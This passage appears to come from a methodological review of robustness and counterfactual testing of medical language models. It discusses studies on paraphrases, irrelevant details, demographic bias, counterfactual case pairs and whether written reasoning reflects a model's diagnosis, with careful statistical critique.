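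The uncertainty depends on how many cases flip both after the paraphrase and on repetition. The formula for paired results in the previous section applies, with *b* as the number of cases that flip only after the paraphrase and *c* as the number that flip only on repetition. If no case flips both times, *b* is 45 and *c* is 20, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.9 to 8.1 points. If all 20 cases that flip on repetition also flip after the paraphrase, *b* is 25 and *c* is 0, and the interval narrows to between 3.1 and 6.9 points.

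Evaluators can remove most of the noise by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word fragment. But a model that is almost evenly split between two diagnoses will then look stable when the test is repeated, even though a tiny edit may change its answer. A meaningless edit, such as adding blank spaces, is a useful additional control.

Many studies report only the change in accuracy. This can hide a lot of instability, because answers that flip from wrong to right offset those that flip from right to wrong.

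### Irrelevant facts and untidy notes

Real patients mention irrelevant things, such as their holidays, that exam questions mostly leave out. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA, removed the answer options and edited the cases in three ways. One version had ten irrelevant sentences about the patient's life scattered through the text, another replaced common terms with abbreviations, and a third was rewritten by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a looser, spoken style. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered each version three times.

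| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Irrelevant sentences (points) | Abbreviations (points) | Rewritten (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | −2.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6 | −3.5 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7 | −2.4 | −3.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0 | −4.8 | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | −5.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 |
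| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | −9.4 | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0 | −6.4 | −1.4 | +1.3 |

The irrelevant sentences hurt the small models most. For the two strongest models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, no edit caused a statistically significant loss. But the significance tests are rough. They count three answers to one case as three separate cases, which overstates the certainty, and they don't account for both versions using the same cases, which usually understates it.

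When the researchers replaced the ten sentences with blank spaces, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.0%, practically the same as on the original cases, so the extra length did not cause the drop. A single irrelevant sentence lowered its score to 35.4%, and five lowered it to 29.2%, about as much as ten did. Putting the ten sentences in one block lowered the score less (to 32.9%) than scattering them through the case.

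In one case, a man's kidneys fail two weeks after doctors put a stent in his heart. The right diagnosis is that cholesterol crystals have broken loose and blocked small vessels. One of the added sentences mentions that he recently had granite countertops installed. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, a connective tissue disease, "due to silica exposure" from the granite. Silica dust is a real risk factor for scleroderma among people who cut stone, but this man is an accountant who only picked out a countertop. The model gpt-oss-120b mentioned the countertops in its reasoning, dismissed them and got the diagnosis right.

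Cai and colleagues had one clinician review the added sentences in 51 cases and another review 51 of the rewritten cases. Neither found a problem, but the altered cases do have some. The original version of the kidney case gives the creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, as a bare number, while the rewritten version calls it "quite high", which partly interprets the result for the reader. A simple word-matching program produced the abbreviations, including "sh" for "she" and "tm" for "temperature", which clinicians hardly ever write. Part of the loss on the abbreviated version may therefore come from garbled text.

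### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT with misspellings, sound-alike words ("decease" for "disease") and deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions, which is fairly reassuring given that the heaviest setting put typing errors into half of the text. Deleting words hurt performance most, but it removes information, so it isn't a true invariance test. The tasks were also quite different from diagnosis: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about notes.

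One of Joshi's examples shows that a higher score is not always a good sign. The dataset labels an abstract on gallbladder cancer as "digestive system disease", but the model had classified it as a neoplasm, meaning a tumour. After edits garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the dataset's label, so its score rose because the most important word had become unreadable.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested models on triage, which is closer to clinical use. In *The Medium is the Message*, they edited patients' messages in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral. On the home-care question, colourful language ("wow", "really") had the largest effect, with a shift rate of 12.9%. The rate was 9.8% for hedging language ("maybe", "sort of"), 7.0% for typing errors and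 6.4% for extra blank spaces.

The blank spaces are the most informative of these edits because they can't carry clinical meaning. If they alone produce a rate of 6.4%, then typing errors add almost nothing, and only about half of the effect of colourful language is due to tone. Cai and colleagues found that blank spaces had no effect on accuracy, but they tested different models on a different task, and answers that changed from right to wrong may have been offset by others that changed from wrong to right.

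Tone may also be relevant, since a patient who writes that the pain is "really" bad may be reporting worse pain. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten physicians to judge original and edited cases, without showing any physician two versions of the same case. They took the majority view of three physicians on the original as the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the unedited cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its score fell by 10.1 points when the cases were edited to use colourful language.

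The team then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across edits to tone and gender, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. The physicians' average rose by 0.8, but that comparison means little because the filter selected cases on which they were stable. The models' losses are harder to dismiss because the models changed their advice after edits that had not changed the physicians' majority view. However, a yes/no recommendation may stay the same even if an edit alters the case somewhat.

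### Drug names and answer options

Tylenol is a brand name for paracetamol, so replacing one name with the other in an exam question should not change a model's answer. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and another exam collection, using pairs of names checked by physicians. Accuracy fell by 1–10%. Gallifant and colleagues suggest this may be because widely used training data contains test questions, and a model that has memorised a question with one drug name may not recognise it with another.

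Later work suggests a second cause. Many generic names end in a syllable that indicates the drug's class, such as "-olol" for beta blockers, and brand names usually don't. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge about 51–59% of the drugs that researchers tested. For another 12–18%, it seemed to rely on such word parts. Replacing "atenolol" with "Tenormin" may therefore remove the model's only information about the drug. The ending is a legitimate clue to the class, but it becomes a shortcut when the question depends on how one drug differs from others in its class.

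The wording of the answer options can also matter. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in difficult clinical questions with a way to decline the remaining ones. GPT-5.2 chose this option in over 50% of cases when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The instructions gave all three the same function, but they differ in ordinary English. A doctor who is sure that the patient has an embolism, but doesn't see it listed, has no reason to say "I don't know". The result shows that the label influences how often the model declines, but is weaker evidence about how the model interprets the patient's case.

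A cleaner version of the test keeps "None of the Above" as the correct choice and adds "I don't know" as another option. GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. When it answered without reasoning first, its rate of wrong answers rose by 3% on the difficult questions and fell by 2% on MedQA. With 400 questions in each set and a temperature of 0.7, changes that small could be random variation between runs.

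### When a patient's identity should matter

Changing the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or income is also an invariance test, but only when the attribute is irrelevant to the diagnosis. For example, lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy if the patient is a woman but not if the patient is a man, so a model that ignored the patient's sex in this case would be dangerous.

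Bayes' rule shows how much an attribute *a* may legitimately count. For two candidate diagnoses *D*₁ and *D*₂ and the other findings *d*,

*P*(*D*₁ | *d*, *a*) / *P*(*D*₂ | *d*, *a*) = [*P*(*D*₁ | *d*) / *P*(*D*₂ | *d*)] × [*P*(*a* | *D*₁, *d*) / *P*(*a* | *D*₂, *d*)]

The attribute should affect the diagnosis only through the last factor. If that factor is close to 1, as it would be for health insurance in the embolism case, the answer should stay the same. Otherwise the answer may change, but only if the other evidence is balanced closely enough for the factor to tip it. Suppose the findings favour embolism over pneumonia by 9 to 1, and among patients with those findings, the attribute is twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those with embolism. The odds are then 4.5 to 1, and embolism is still the right answer.

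Before anyone runs the model, clinicians can write down whether the attribute should matter in each case, in which direction, roughly how strongly, and on what evidence. A changed answer is medically justified if it goes in the expected direction and the expected shift is large enough to warrant it. Consistent changes without such a justification are bias. For treatment and triage, clinicians must also consider safety and practicality, because pregnancy rules out some drugs and a patient without a home can't follow advice to rest at home.

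The direction of the flips matters more here than their number. If swapping men for women flips as many answers towards more care as towards less, the model is unstable, but if most flips go one way, it is treating the groups differently.

The largest study of this kind is Omar and colleagues' *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no demographic label, and the other 31 had various labels. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, which is clearly bias under the rule above because income has no bearing on whether a patient needs a scan. Differences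 in depression rates between groups might justify a small increase in mental health assessments, but not a sixfold one.

The results for gender swaps are less clear. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues found a shift rate of 7.8% on the home-care question after swapping the patient's gender. This is weak evidence of gender bias, because the rate for blank spaces was 6.4%. Their better evidence is that, after the blank-space edit, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The team had excluded conditions specific to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, but sex can still be evidence in some of the remaining cases because it affects the likely causes of common symptoms such as chest pain.

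### The report that 94% of correct answers failed

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used red-teaming, an automated search for failures, to test 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Nature Health* published their study, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, in July 2026. The abstract reports that "94% of previously correct answers failed under dynamic robustness testing."

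For each model, the team took 100 MedQA questions that the model had answered correctly. A second model then edited each question, looked at the tested model's answer, and tried other edits until the answer was wrong or five rounds had passed. The 94% is the median share of questions on which at least one edit produced a wrong answer. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

This is different from the chance that an edit changes an answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *r* attempts is

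1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

In the earlier example, 4% of answers flipped when the question was merely repeated. At that rate, five attempts would "break" 18% of the answers without any meaningful edit. At the 9% rate seen after a paraphrase, they would break 38%. To reach 94%, each attempt would need a 43% success rate. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but the real ones were not, since the attacking model chose each edit based on earlier answers.

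Only three of the six types of edit leave the correct answer unchanged: irrelevant statements, misleading remarks and additional wrong options. The other three change it, by replacing the correct option with "none", by asking which treatments are *not* appropriate, or by inserting an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C, for the model to spot. Asking which treatments are not appropriate was the most effective edit, with an average success rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but the reversed question is also harder, because the model had to select every correct option and a partly correct selection counted as a failure.

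Faulty edits also cause problems for any search that stops at the first wrong answer. Physicians who checked samples found that 14% of the expanded option lists were invalid. A sensible answer to an invalid question gets marked wrong, so invalid edits are probably more common among the recorded failures than among all edits.

The study shows that an automated attacker can find a damaging edit for most questions, which is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses. The 94% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary variation in a hospital's notes will change a diagnosis. A hospital that wants to know that needs an average over typical edits, with a baseline for noise.

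The same caution applies to the team's results on patient identity. For each of 415 questions, an attacking model chose whichever of 16 labels, such as "unhoused patient" or "very high income patient", seemed most likely to change the answer. Adding the label changed 24% of answers. This test controlled for noise better, because the researchers compared the majority of five answers before the edit with the majority of five after it. But they had selected questions likely to expose bias and included little clinical detail, so the rate for a random label on a fully described patient is presumably lower. Adding one sentence that invited a common reasoning error, such as deferring to a department head's opinion, changed 81% of answers. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a senior colleague's opinion is a kind of evidence.

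### Stability in a model that ignores the patient

In the 2026 triage study, edits affected MedGemma-27B the least of the five models. It lost only 1.3 points on the cases where physicians' answers did not change, but it also had the lowest accuracy before the edits. The four models in *The MedPerturb Dataset* almost never advised patients to manage at home and almost always recommended a test, so edits had little room to change their answers.

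Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability in that dataset by mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer before an edit helps predict the answer after it. The medical students scored higher than the models, and the team concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style. But mutual information is necessarily low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommended a test for every patient would score zero even though its answers never changed.

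The same model would get a perfect flip rate without reading the case, so an evaluator also needs counterfactual case pairs.

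## Changing the findings that should change the diagnosis

In a counterfactual case pair, the findings that distinguish two competing diseases point to one in the first version and the other in the second, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions must get at least one wrong.

### Building a pair from the embolism case

The evaluator first chooses two diseases that cause similar complaints but need different treatment, such as pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The next job is to go through the case and mark every detail that favours one over the other. All the marked details have to change, and the rest stays word for word. The embolism version might read as follows, with the marked details in italics:

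> A 58-year-old has been breathless since yesterday, with a sharp pain on breathing in. *Two weeks ago the patient had a knee replaced. The left calf is swollen and tender.* The temperature is *36.8 °C*. There is *no cough*. The chest radiograph *is clear*. The patient's daughter drove them in.

The pneumonia version keeps the same sentences in the same order:

> A 58-year-old has been breathless since yesterday, with a sharp pain on breathing in. *The patient has had no recent operation. Both calves are normal.* The temperature is *38.9 °C*. There is *a cough with purulent sputum*. The chest radiograph *shows consolidation of the right lower lobe*. The patient's daughter drove them in.

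The evaluator has to replace the embolism findings with pneumonia findings. Deleting the embolism findings isn't enough, because a patient with a normal temperature and a clear radiograph doesn't look like a pneumonia patient either.

Language models can edit the cases. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to find a group of related facts that support the diagnosis, then negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken or replace them, and leave everything else unchanged. This makes it practical to produce thousands of pairs of original and edited cases, but the editing model may miss a detail that still supports the original diagnosis.

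Clinicians then have to confirm both answers. Ideally, each clinician sees only one version of a case and diagnoses it without knowing the intended answer. The evaluator keeps the pair if the clinicians reach the intended diagnosis for both versions. Asking them only whether the intended diagnosis is reasonable is a weaker check, because more than one diagnosis can be reasonable for the same patient.

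### Two measures for a set of pairs

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 pairs. It correctly diagnoses 800 of the original versions, called controls. On the edited versions of those 800, it gives the old diagnosis 240 times, the correct new one 500 times, and some other disease 60 times.

The *bias trap rate* is the share of correctly diagnosed controls whose edited version still gets the old diagnosis:

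240 / 800 = 30%

*Robust accuracy* is the share of all pairs in which the model gets both versions right:

500 / 1,000 = 50%

The two measures have different denominators, and neither counts the third diseases separately. The *correct-switch rate* is therefore a useful addition. It is the share of correctly diagnosed controls whose edited version gets the new diagnosis, which here is 500 / 800, or 62.5%.

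### MedEinst

The first two measures come from the largest set of such pairs, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built for 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, a psychologists' term for fixation on a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one. The patients come from DDXPlus, a large collection of synthetic cases that a program generated from a medical knowledge base. The team made 5,383 pairs in four stages:

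1. *Filtering.* From 226,814 DDXPlus patients, they kept those for whom the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5%.
2. *Narration.* A language model turned each patient's list of symptoms and history into a first-person account.
3. *Rewriting.* A model picked the single phrase that most favoured the original diagnosis over the competitor. It replaced this with a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's description of the competitor and rewrote that one sentence.
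4. *Verification.* GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the result, and the pair stayed if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs on seven yes/no points, such as whether both versions were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. They passed 96.1% of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues say a valid pair had to satisfy all seven points, but only 94.3% passed the point that pairs failed most often, so the share passing all seven can't have been 96.1%. The standard may have been looser than described, but the physicians evidently objected to few pairs.

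The team tested 15 models and two agents, programs that run a model (here Qwen3-32B) through several rounds of discussion. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by control accuracy.

| Model | Control right (%) | Both right (%) | Bias trap rate (%) | Correct-switch rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 | 26.1 |
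| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.1 | 11.1 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.9 | 11.7 | 53.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 11.4 | 43.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 39.7 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| DyLAN (agent) | 32.1 | 8.1 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
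| MDAgent (agent) | 29.7 | 10.3 | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| Lingshu-32B | 27.7 | 6.2 | 54.2 | 22.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| Med42-8B | 6.5 | 1.2 | 44.0 | 18.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the controls but had bias trap rates above 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models form stronger expectations and so are more likely to overlook contrary evidence. The last column doesn't support this for GPT-5, whose correct-switch rate was practically the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When they failed to switch correctly, GPT-5 more often repeated the old diagnosis, while Claude more often named a third disease. Gemini did switch less often than most models.

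Chen and colleagues also built an agent that makes Qwen3-32B list the evidence for and against each candidate disease. It got 69.5% of the controls right, up from 40.3%, after learning from 853 training cases on the same 49 diseases. Its correct-switch rate rose much less, from 29.5% to 34.8%.

The team had GPT-5 sort its own errors by how it had handled the decisive finding in its written reasoning, and human experts checked a subset. In over 35% of the errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the finding ("blindness"). In another 43% it mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight ("underthinking"), and in 22% it explained the finding away ("overthinking"). The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors. A finding missing from the written reasoning may still have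 influenced the answer, so "blindness" doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 overlooked it.

### How far the test itself causes the failures

Although Chen and colleagues call the controls typical presentations, the first stage kept only patients for whom DDXPlus rated two diagnoses as almost equally likely. This helps explain why GPT-5 got barely half of the controls right. A near-tie is a good starting point because a small edit should be enough to change which diagnosis is more likely, but it also makes a right answer on the control weak evidence of competence. A guesser who always narrowed the case down to the correct two diseases and then tossed a coin would get 50% of the controls right, with a bias trap rate of 50% and a robust accuracy of 25%, which is higher than any model's in the table.

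Answers are also unstable when two diagnoses are nearly tied. Chen and colleagues don't report rerunning the unedited controls, the noise baseline described in the previous section, so some of the answers that changed might have changed even without the edits.

Replacing a single phrase can leave much evidence for the old diagnosis in place. In the paper's worked example, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing pain on the right side of his chest, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen. In the control, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the answer is pneumothorax. The edited version replaces that history with a clot in a deep vein, which changes the answer to pulmonary embolism. Pneumothorax runs in his family in both versions.

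In the edited version, embolism is a serious possibility but not clearly the right answer. An earlier clot and a fast pulse each add 1.5 points to the Wells score, for a total of 3. That is below the "likely" range unless the doctor considers embolism the leading diagnosis, which adds another 3. A young smoker with one-sided chest pain and a family history of pneumothorax may well have a pneumothorax, which a chest radiograph would show. A model that keeps the old diagnosis has made a debatable choice, but it would be dangerous if it stopped anybody from looking for a clot.

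The checks on the pairs would not reliably catch this. The three judging models assessed whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely", which can be true even when the old one is just as likely. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, later repeated the old diagnosis in more than half of the edited cases whose controls they had diagnosed correctly. The physicians rated the pairs but did not diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

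The synthetic patients are another reason for doubt. The knowledge base behind DDXPlus determines the correct answer in both versions, and a doctor might weigh the findings differently. The sample case also doesn't read much like a natural account, since it lists the pain as "heartbreaking" and rates its speed of onset as 9 out of 10.

MedEinst shows that these models often keep a diagnosis after a finding that supported it is replaced by one that supports a competing diagnosis, but the size of the bias trap rates is much less trustworthy.

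### Pairs that clinicians wrote

Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) built *MamaBench* without synthetic patients. A three-member medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, women's health and sick children, in the words a patient or parent might use. Within each pair, they changed as few details as they could, such as a symptom, its severity or timing, or a risk factor.

Newer models did much better on these pairs. GPT-5.4 got 77.4% of the base cases right and both cases right in 57.6% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0% and 60.8%, and GLM-5 got only 54.8% and 27.2%. Adewuyi and colleagues report bias trap rates of 25.6%, 25.8% and 50.4% for the three models, but they count *any* wrong answer on the edited case. Counted that way, GPT-5 failed 71% of the time in MedEinst. The difference between that and GPT-5.4's 25.6% may come partly from better models and partly from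 clearer cases, and no model was tested on both sets.

Under this broader definition, GPT-4o's "bias trap rate" of 35.9% in one set-up doesn't show that the model was holding on to an earlier diagnosis. In that set-up, GPT-4o answered with the help of a system that looks up clinical reference material. It got the edited version right for 107 of the 167 base cases it had answered correctly (64.1%) and for 32 of the 50 it had got wrong (64.0%). Success on the base case made almost no difference, so the "bias trap rate" is just GPT-4o's error rate on the edited cases. The grading adds uncertainty because the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was strict about details that change treatment. A model could therefore fail if it named the right disease at the wrong severity.

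### Finding out which detail mattered

When a model correctly changes its diagnosis after we change several findings, we can't tell from that alone which of them caused the switch. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) split each of 500 DDXPlus patient cases into eight pieces of evidence and tested five small open models on every combination of those pieces. For each combination, they measured how strongly the model preferred a diagnosis to the closest alternative.

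Most of the strong effects made clinical sense. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of them and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group that the researchers had flagged as suspicious because the absence of a finding increased support for a diagnosis. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for an asthma attack. The sample deliberately included many suspicious effects, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common invalid effects are.

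Liao and colleagues also removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness, from cases in which the patient had the disease. BioMistral-7B then changed its diagnosis. Qwen2.5-7B kept its diagnosis but preferred it much less strongly. A flip rate would have counted only BioMistral-7B's change.

An evaluator can also take any pair that a model has passed and restore the original findings one at a time. If the model switched from embolism to pneumonia, and restoring "no cough" alone switches it back to embolism, the model is giving too much weight to the cough.

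### Changing vital signs by degrees

Many findings matter by degree. A heart rate of 120 is more worrying than one of 100, and a model's estimate of risk should reflect that. Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DeVisE* using the admission notes of 1,001 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They produced 166,731 edited notes, each with a single change to one of six vital signs or to the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. Eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

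The researchers graded each vital sign from very low through normal to very high. They counted a prediction as moving in the right direction if the predicted risk or length of stay rose when the value moved away from normal, or fell when it moved closer. They used both the full notes and short templates that contained little besides the vital signs and demographics. The averages over the eight models were:

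| Prediction and type of note | Right direction (%) | Predicted category changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full notes | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| Death, templates | 87.9 | 21.9 |
| Length of stay, full notes | 65.2 | 3.4 |
| Length of stay, templates | 81.0 | 29.0 |

Random movement would give roughly 50% in the first column. The models evidently distinguish worrying vital signs from reassuring ones, but less consistently when the number appears in a long note. The low rate of changed categories in the full notes isn't necessarily a fault, since one vital sign should rarely outweigh everything else in a patient's record.

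GPT-OSS-120B's results show why an evaluator needs both columns. On the templates, it predicted death or survival with 93% accuracy, but only 7% of the patients died, and its other scores match those of a model that predicts survival for everybody. Its predicted category changed after 1.6% of edits, yet the underlying probability moved in the right direction after 82.4% of them. For length of stay, its predicted category changed after 27.2% of edits, but the direction was right only 51.2% of the time.

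DeVisE tests whether predictions rise in the right order more than whether they rise by the right amount. Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether the average prediction rose with each step in severity, and it did in over 90% of the checks. But averages can hide many individual errors. Phi4-14B passed every such check for death on the full notes, yet its predictions moved the wrong way in 27% of individual edits. The study also doesn't set a clinical standard for how much the risk should rise at each step.

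Some of the "wrong" movements are defensible. The scale treats a systolic blood pressure of 120–139 as worse than one of 90–119, but for a patient in intensive care, 125 is hardly worse than 92. Blood pressure accounts for 37% of all edits. Changing one number at a time can also produce impossible patients, such as one whose systolic pressure is lower than the diastolic. The length-of-stay results are also weak because the models could barely do the task, with only 23–31% accuracy on four categories of about equal size.

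Among the demographic edits, changing age had the largest effect, as expected. But changing gender or ethnicity also changed the predicted category in up to 23% of cases. Most models predicted longer stays for Black patients, and shorter ones for women and for Asian and White patients. These predictions may reflect real differences in how long hospitals keep these groups, but such differences would not make ethnicity a good reason to expect a longer illness.

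### Questions written to defeat habit

MedEinst builds on an earlier test of the Einstellung effect. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). In each, a familiar cue suggests a familiar answer, but another detail makes that answer wrong. One question describes a patient who takes anticoagulants, which usually points to a bleed in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Other questions give a laboratory value near a well-known cutoff and then describe a patient for whom the usual cutoff doesn't apply. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information.

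Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. When a patient with an amputation had an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The models were also overconfident, in that they tended to repeat the same wrong answer when asked again.

Physicians also had trouble with these questions, and on 20 of them at least three of the five chose the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues argue that those 20 questions are sound because a flawed question should produce inconsistent answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. That reasoning holds for ambiguous questions, but if the answer key is wrong, a good model would be marked wrong every time.

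The larger problem is that the questions have no ordinary counterparts. If a model misses the question about the patient without a brain, it may be defaulting to the usual answer or failing because the scenario is bizarre. Asking the same question about an anticoagulated patient *with* a brain would help separate these explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

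In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) gave the same questions to newer models, and two scored above the physicians' 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78%, o3 68%, an updated DeepSeek-R1 56% and Claude Sonnet 4 53%. The older GPT-4o scored 34%, and random guessing scored 23%. The comparison with physicians is approximate because the researchers did not retest physicians and removed the letters from the answer options. The questions are also public, so the newer models may have trained on them.

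Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on these questions, had one of the worst bias trap rates in MedEinst. The most likely explanation is that the two tests require different skills. Kim's questions usually contain a detail that rules out the familiar answer, while MedEinst's edits often just make another answer somewhat more likely. A model could be good at noticing contradictions but still often fail to revise a diagnosis when the evidence only shifts toward another one.

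### Reading the two flip rates together

Neither flip rate means much on its own, as three invented models show:

| | Flips after irrelevant edits (%) | Flips after relevant edits (%) | Correct switches after relevant edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at everything | 60 | 65 | 25 |
| Discriminates | 5 | 85 | 80 |

The second model looks fairly responsive if the evaluator counts only flips on the relevant edits, but it flips nearly as often when nothing important has changed, and many of its new answers are wrong. Only the third model responds mainly to the findings that matter. The difference between the two flip rates (0, 5 and 80 points for the three models) is a useful summary if the evaluator also reports how often each model switches to the correct diagnosis.

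Comparing relevant and irrelevant edits is fair only if both are made to the same cases and are similar in size. In the embolism case, an irrelevant edit would replace the same five details with others that leave the diagnosis unchanged. For example, the knee replacement might become a hip replacement, and the tenderness might move from the left calf to the right. If the model's answer changes as often after these edits as after the relevant ones, the model is probably reacting to the amount of new text.

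Published results rarely show how the same model responds both to changes that should affect its answer and to changes that should not. Among the models with such results, MedGemma-27B comes closest to never changing its answer. It was the most stable of the five models that Gourabathina and colleagues tested with changes of tone and gender. In MedEinst, it repeated the original diagnosis in 53.9% of the edited cases whose original versions it had diagnosed correctly. The first study tested triage and the second tested diagnosis, so this evidence is only suggestive.

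*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports how six models responded to irrelevant and relevant edits of the same 150 MedQA questions. Adding a phrase about the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of answers. For the relevant edits, each model had to make the smallest realistic change that would make a particular other option correct, then answer the new version. Only 25.3% of these attempts succeeded. MedGemma-27B did best on both measures, changing 16.0% of its answers after the irrelevant edits and succeeding in 63.3% of its attempts at relevant ones.

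The 25.3% mostly measures how well the models write edits. In a case of apparent Crohn's disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman and then kept its answer. Keeping the answer was correct, but the attempt counted as a failure. No clinician checked either set of edits, and the irrelevant ones also have faults. The added phrase sometimes described a 45-year-old at the start of a case about a newborn.

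In the triage study, physicians' accuracy hardly changed after irrelevant edits, which gives a standard for judging models on those edits. None of MedEinst, MamaBench and DeVisE measured how often physicians switch correctly after relevant edits, so it is hard to say whether a rate of 60% or 80% is good. Evaluators who validate their pairs by having clinicians diagnose both versions blind will already have the data to calculate the physicians' rate. They only need to do so before discarding the pairs on which the clinicians disagreed with the intended answer.

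## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model can switch diagnoses correctly on every counterfactual pair and still write reasoning that played no part in its choice. Many researchers nevertheless rely on the written reasoning as an account of what the model computed. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 14 of the 35 papers about medicine did this.

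A correlation between the quality of a model's diagnoses and the quality of its justifications does not show that the written reasoning produced the diagnoses. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models diagnosed hospital patients and justified their diagnoses, and the two scores were closely correlated (0.85). The researchers took this to rule out "superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", but a model that matched patterns and then wrote a textbook justification for each answer would produce the same correlation.

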